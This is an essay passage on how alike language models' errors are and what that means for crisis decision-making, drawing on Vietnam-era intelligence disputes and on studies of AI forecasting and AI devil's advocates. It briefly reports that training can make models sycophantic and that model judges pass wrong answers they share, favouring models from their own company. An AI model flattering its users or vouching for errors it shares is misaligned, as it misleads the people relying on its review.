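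Three copies of one source always agree and are right 80 percent of the time, so the second and third copies add nothing. Real sources fall somewhere between copying and full independence. A simple model assumes that all three sources repeat a common answer in some share of cases and judge independently in the rest. That share is the correlation between any two sources' mistakes.

| Correlation between mistakes | All three agree | Right when they agree |
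|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 98.5% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 91.3% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 86.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

As the sources become more alike, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A leader who doesn't know about the overlap may well find the increased agreement reassuring.

By the same arithmetic, the regional specialist is worth consulting even if she is right less often than the model. Suppose she is right 70 percent of the time, the model is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are right 90 percent of the time. Consulting a second copy of the model instead would leave the leader's chance of being right at 80 percent. When the specialist disagrees with the model, the chance that the model is right drops to 63 percent, which is a good reason to look for more evidence.

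### How alike are the models?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim that language models are alike. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor about time. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 on a computer measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a page about wealth and self-help.

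Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request will look somewhat alike. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8 for similarity, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as convergence. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study passed that level two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remained.

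In their own test with 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river, but less common images also appeared, and changing the request produced more variety. A staff that wants unusual explanations of the launcher movement may therefore be able to get them by asking for them, but if it asks only once, it will probably get the most common one.

Shared mistakes do harm in a crisis, while similar metaphors do not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly had picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with an expected 13 percent.

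Models from the same company shared more errors, but the company accounted for only 2 to 7 percentage points on these leaderboards. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. An agency that buys from a different supplier than another agency may therefore get less independence than it expects, especially if both insist on the best model available.

The comparison with random choice probably overstates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract independent people too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of excess agreement depends on the baseline and on the choice of models and questions. None of these studies used secret intelligence about a foreign government.

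Forecasts are closer to crisis advice. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure can overstate how similar the models are, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every model faced the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always said 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. The study also used older models. Still, all three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, so averaging their forecasts would have kept the bias.

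Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced human forecasters on Metaculus after ChatGPT's release. He found no influence that he could distinguish from the effect of people learning the truth, but his test was too weak to rule out a modest one. These forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, and a tired staff officer may be easier to influence than they are.

Researchers at a forecasting company found that the remaining differences between models are useful. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested every way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy, yet removing it from the best team hurt the team's performance more than removing any other model, because its forecasts were less like the rest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. The sample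 is small and the paper gives no margins of error, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic for the specialist.

Repeating one model helps least. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.679 between runs of the same model. A standard formula converts a correlation $\rho$ among $N$ forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

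$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.679} \approx 1.4$$

Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single copy 70.2 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) makes the reason clearer. It studied 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. Each model's repeated answers to a question scattered independently around that model's own average. Averaging them removed the scatter but not the error in the average, and other models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. An official who gets the same answer about the launchers ten times therefore knows that the answer is stable, but not whether it is correct.

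### Who has a reason to shade the answer?

People inflated body counts for the sake of their careers, and in the order-of-battle dispute more senior officers faced the same pressure. Colonel Gains Hawkins, who had managed the command's estimates, later testified that he had defended figures he believed were too low. He knew his superiors wanted those figures, but had privately told Adams that the real numbers were higher.

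A language model has no promotion to lose, so if a staff gave it Adams's documents and asked for a total, it wouldn't hold back for fear of Westmoreland. But training can make it sycophantic, and a headquarters can add standing instructions to every request, so its answers can be distorted without anyone on the staff intending it. One such instruction could be to use the official definition of enemy forces, which would sound like a sensible rule for consistency but in 1967 would have removed the self-defence militia from every estimate.

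In Vietnam, pressure from above had to pass through people, and some of them were troubled by it. Hawkins confided in a rival analyst, Adams kept copies of documents and spent years publicising them, and the district adviser talked to congressional investigators. An instruction to a model passes through far fewer people, so fewer can object or testify afterwards. The instruction may leave a better written record than a general's hint, but only if somebody keeps it and an outsider can read it.

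Analysts who use the model still have career incentives, but these may have changed more than their superiors realise. An officer in Vietnam gained by reporting a high body count, whereas an analyst with an AI tool may gain by reporting quickly, whatever the answer is. Errors made in haste can go in any direction, so they are less systematic than inflated body counts, but they become systematic if every hurried analyst accepts the same model's first answer.

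An analyst with little time will also be tempted to have another model check the work. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that they marked wrong answers as correct when they shared the mistake. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A second model can catch an error that only the first one made, but it is much less likely to catch one that both have learned, and the briefing will describe the work as "independently reviewed" in either case.

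### Devil's advocates

Yarhi-Milo's remedy, according to Head Topics, is AI that challenges decision-makers by generating the strongest competing explanations, separating facts from inferences and making uncertainty visible. Governments have tried giving this job to people, and James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House until 1966, saw how it could fail. In his 1968 *Atlantic* article, *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, he described the "domestication of dissenters".

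Thomson's main example was George Ball, the under secretary of state, who argued against escalation from 1964. Thomson wrote that Ball's colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and asked him to speak from time to time. Ball presumably felt he had done his duty, the others felt they had given the case for restraint a full hearing, and the escalation continued. Johnson similarly greeted his aide Bill Moyers with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."

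Ball disputed part of this story in his memoirs. He wrote that Johnson had called him the devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard of his opposition would think he was playing a role, when he had meant every word. His correction makes the episode worse, because it means a senior official's real opinion was treated as a procedure because of a label.

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) suggests that such a label matters. In the experiment, small groups discussed a problem with a member who either sincerely disagreed or had been told to play devil's advocate. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions, even when the other groups knew that their devil's advocate really believed the position, which was close to Ball's situation. A cabinet has more at stake than a small group in a laboratory, but the result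 fits Thomson's account well.

An AI devil's advocate has some advantages over Ball. Thomson observed that officials kept quiet about one decision to preserve their influence over the next, and a model has no influence to preserve. It can also raise an objection that a junior officer would rather not raise under her own name. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested models that argued either against an AI system's recommendation or against the majority of the group. It found evidence that arguing against the recommendation could help groups follow the AI more appropriately, without adding much to their workload. The finding is modest, but useful where an AI's recommendations carry authority they haven't earned.

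In a newer experiment on rank, Soohwan Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people into groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior. When a language model raised counterarguments, people described the atmosphere as more flexible and were more satisfied with both the discussion and the outcome, especially those in the minority. The model may have made room for dissent, or it may only have had the effect Thomson described in the meetings with Ball, where everyone felt better and the policy stayed the same. To find out which, researchers would have to measure whether groups changed bad decisions and whether the junior member's own knowledge reached the others.

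Neither experiment compared the AI with a sincere human dissenter. Nemeth's results give some reason to expect the AI to do worse, since everyone knows it was instructed to disagree. It also draws on much the same evidence and training as the assessment it attacks, so it may share the assessment's mistakes. Adams could embarrass the command because he had a document that its officers had overlooked, but a devil's advocate without such a document can only argue about those already under discussion.

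A staff could still use the model's objections to decide whom to invite. Suppose one objection is that the assessment of the launchers assumes the general in charge is loyal to his president. The chair could note the objection, feel that the meeting has been thorough and move on. Or she could ask who in the government knows the general, and telephone that person before the meeting continues. Ball's colleagues always let him finish, but he had no chair who would postpone a decision until someone had answered him.
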